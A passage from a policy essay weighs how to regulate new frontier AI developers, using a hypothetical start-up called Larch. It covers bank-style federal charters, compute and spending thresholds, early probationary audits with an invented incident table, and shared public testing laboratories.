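None of these rules does much about the problem of staff at a new developer being strangers to one another. A regulator can require a developer to have a safety chief, but not one who has worked with the head of training for five years. Founders can do more by hiring people who already know one another.

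Licensing is the most restrictive option. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan to require every AI company to have a federal charter. A new authority would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would have to approve the rest. Each company would need an independent chief safety officer who reports to its board. The government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release.

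Having no revenue would not exempt Larch from this plan. The safety officer and the board seats would also force it to decide early who is responsible for what. But frontier developers often reach a $1 billion valuation with their first large funding round, and if a company has never had to use its incident procedure, a licensing official can judge only the written version. If Congress took two years to approve a charter, many start-ups would run out of money before anybody learned whether they were safe.

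Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Washington State, also wants to reduce the power of the largest companies. Her plan would stop a company from owning both AI systems and the computing infrastructure behind them. The plan combines a high barrier to entry with limits on incumbents, so its effect on competition is hard to predict. It is still a framework and doesn't define "AI company."

A rule triggered by computing or spending lets a company open freely and imposes duties once it does something potentially dangerous. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would apply to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue passes $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research passes $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The framework would cover Larch because of its spending. It would not cover a start-up that spent $900 million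 a year and stayed under the revenue limit, even if its model were just as capable.

Anthropic has turned the framework into a draft federal bill. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review covered developers and could be paid by them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* says the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If the override also covered developers below Anthropic's thresholds, a small newcomer could lose its state duty to report incidents without gaining a federal one.

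Every trigger has practical problems. Private companies rarely publish their revenue or research spending, so outsiders may not know which companies have passed a threshold based on either. A developer can tell before training whether a planned run will exceed a computing threshold, but that threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. Using more than one trigger would make it harder for a company to stay below the thresholds.

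Probation would let Larch start work on condition that an auditor visits early. The federal program for new truckers works this way. The auditor could ask who stopped the last unsafe release, check how long the company took to notice an incident, and watch the staff rehearse withdrawing a model. An audit tests roles and routines better than a licence application does, because by then the company has started to use them.

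The timing of an audit matters a great deal. The next table reuses the invented example and assumes that an audit immediately halves a newcomer's incident rate for the rest of its first three years.

| When the audit takes effect | Expected incidents from the ten newcomers |
|---|---|
| First day | 6.85 |
| After 3 months | 7.2 |
| After 12 months | 8.35 |
| After 3 years and 3 months | 10.9 |

With the timing from the Illinois example, shown in the last row, the audit prevents none of the extra incidents that come from newness. Nobody has shown that an audit would halve the incident rate at an AI developer, and it is unclear from the trucking program's results whether its audits prevent crashes. But a government that expects the first three years to be the most dangerous has little reason to schedule the first audit after them.

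Even three months after founding may be a poor time to audit a frontier developer, because some spend a year or more raising money and buying computing time before they have a model worth testing. Audits before the first very large training run and before the first release would match the risk better than one set for a fixed number of months after founding.

A shared testing service would give newcomers some of what older companies have built for themselves. Larch could send its model to a public laboratory whose staff had already tested whether dozens of other models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so it would not have to invent every test itself. Commuter airlines in Allegheny's network seem to have benefited from a similar arrangement with that larger airline.

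SB 53 takes a modest step in this direction by providing for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support AI research and safety testing and have expert staff to help users. That part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also lets smaller companies ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

But if every developer relies on the same tests, they may all miss the same danger, which would weaken one argument for having more developers. A shared laboratory should therefore accept new tests from outsiders and let companies add their own. Larch would also still need someone with the authority to act if the laboratory reports that a model is dangerous a few days before its release.
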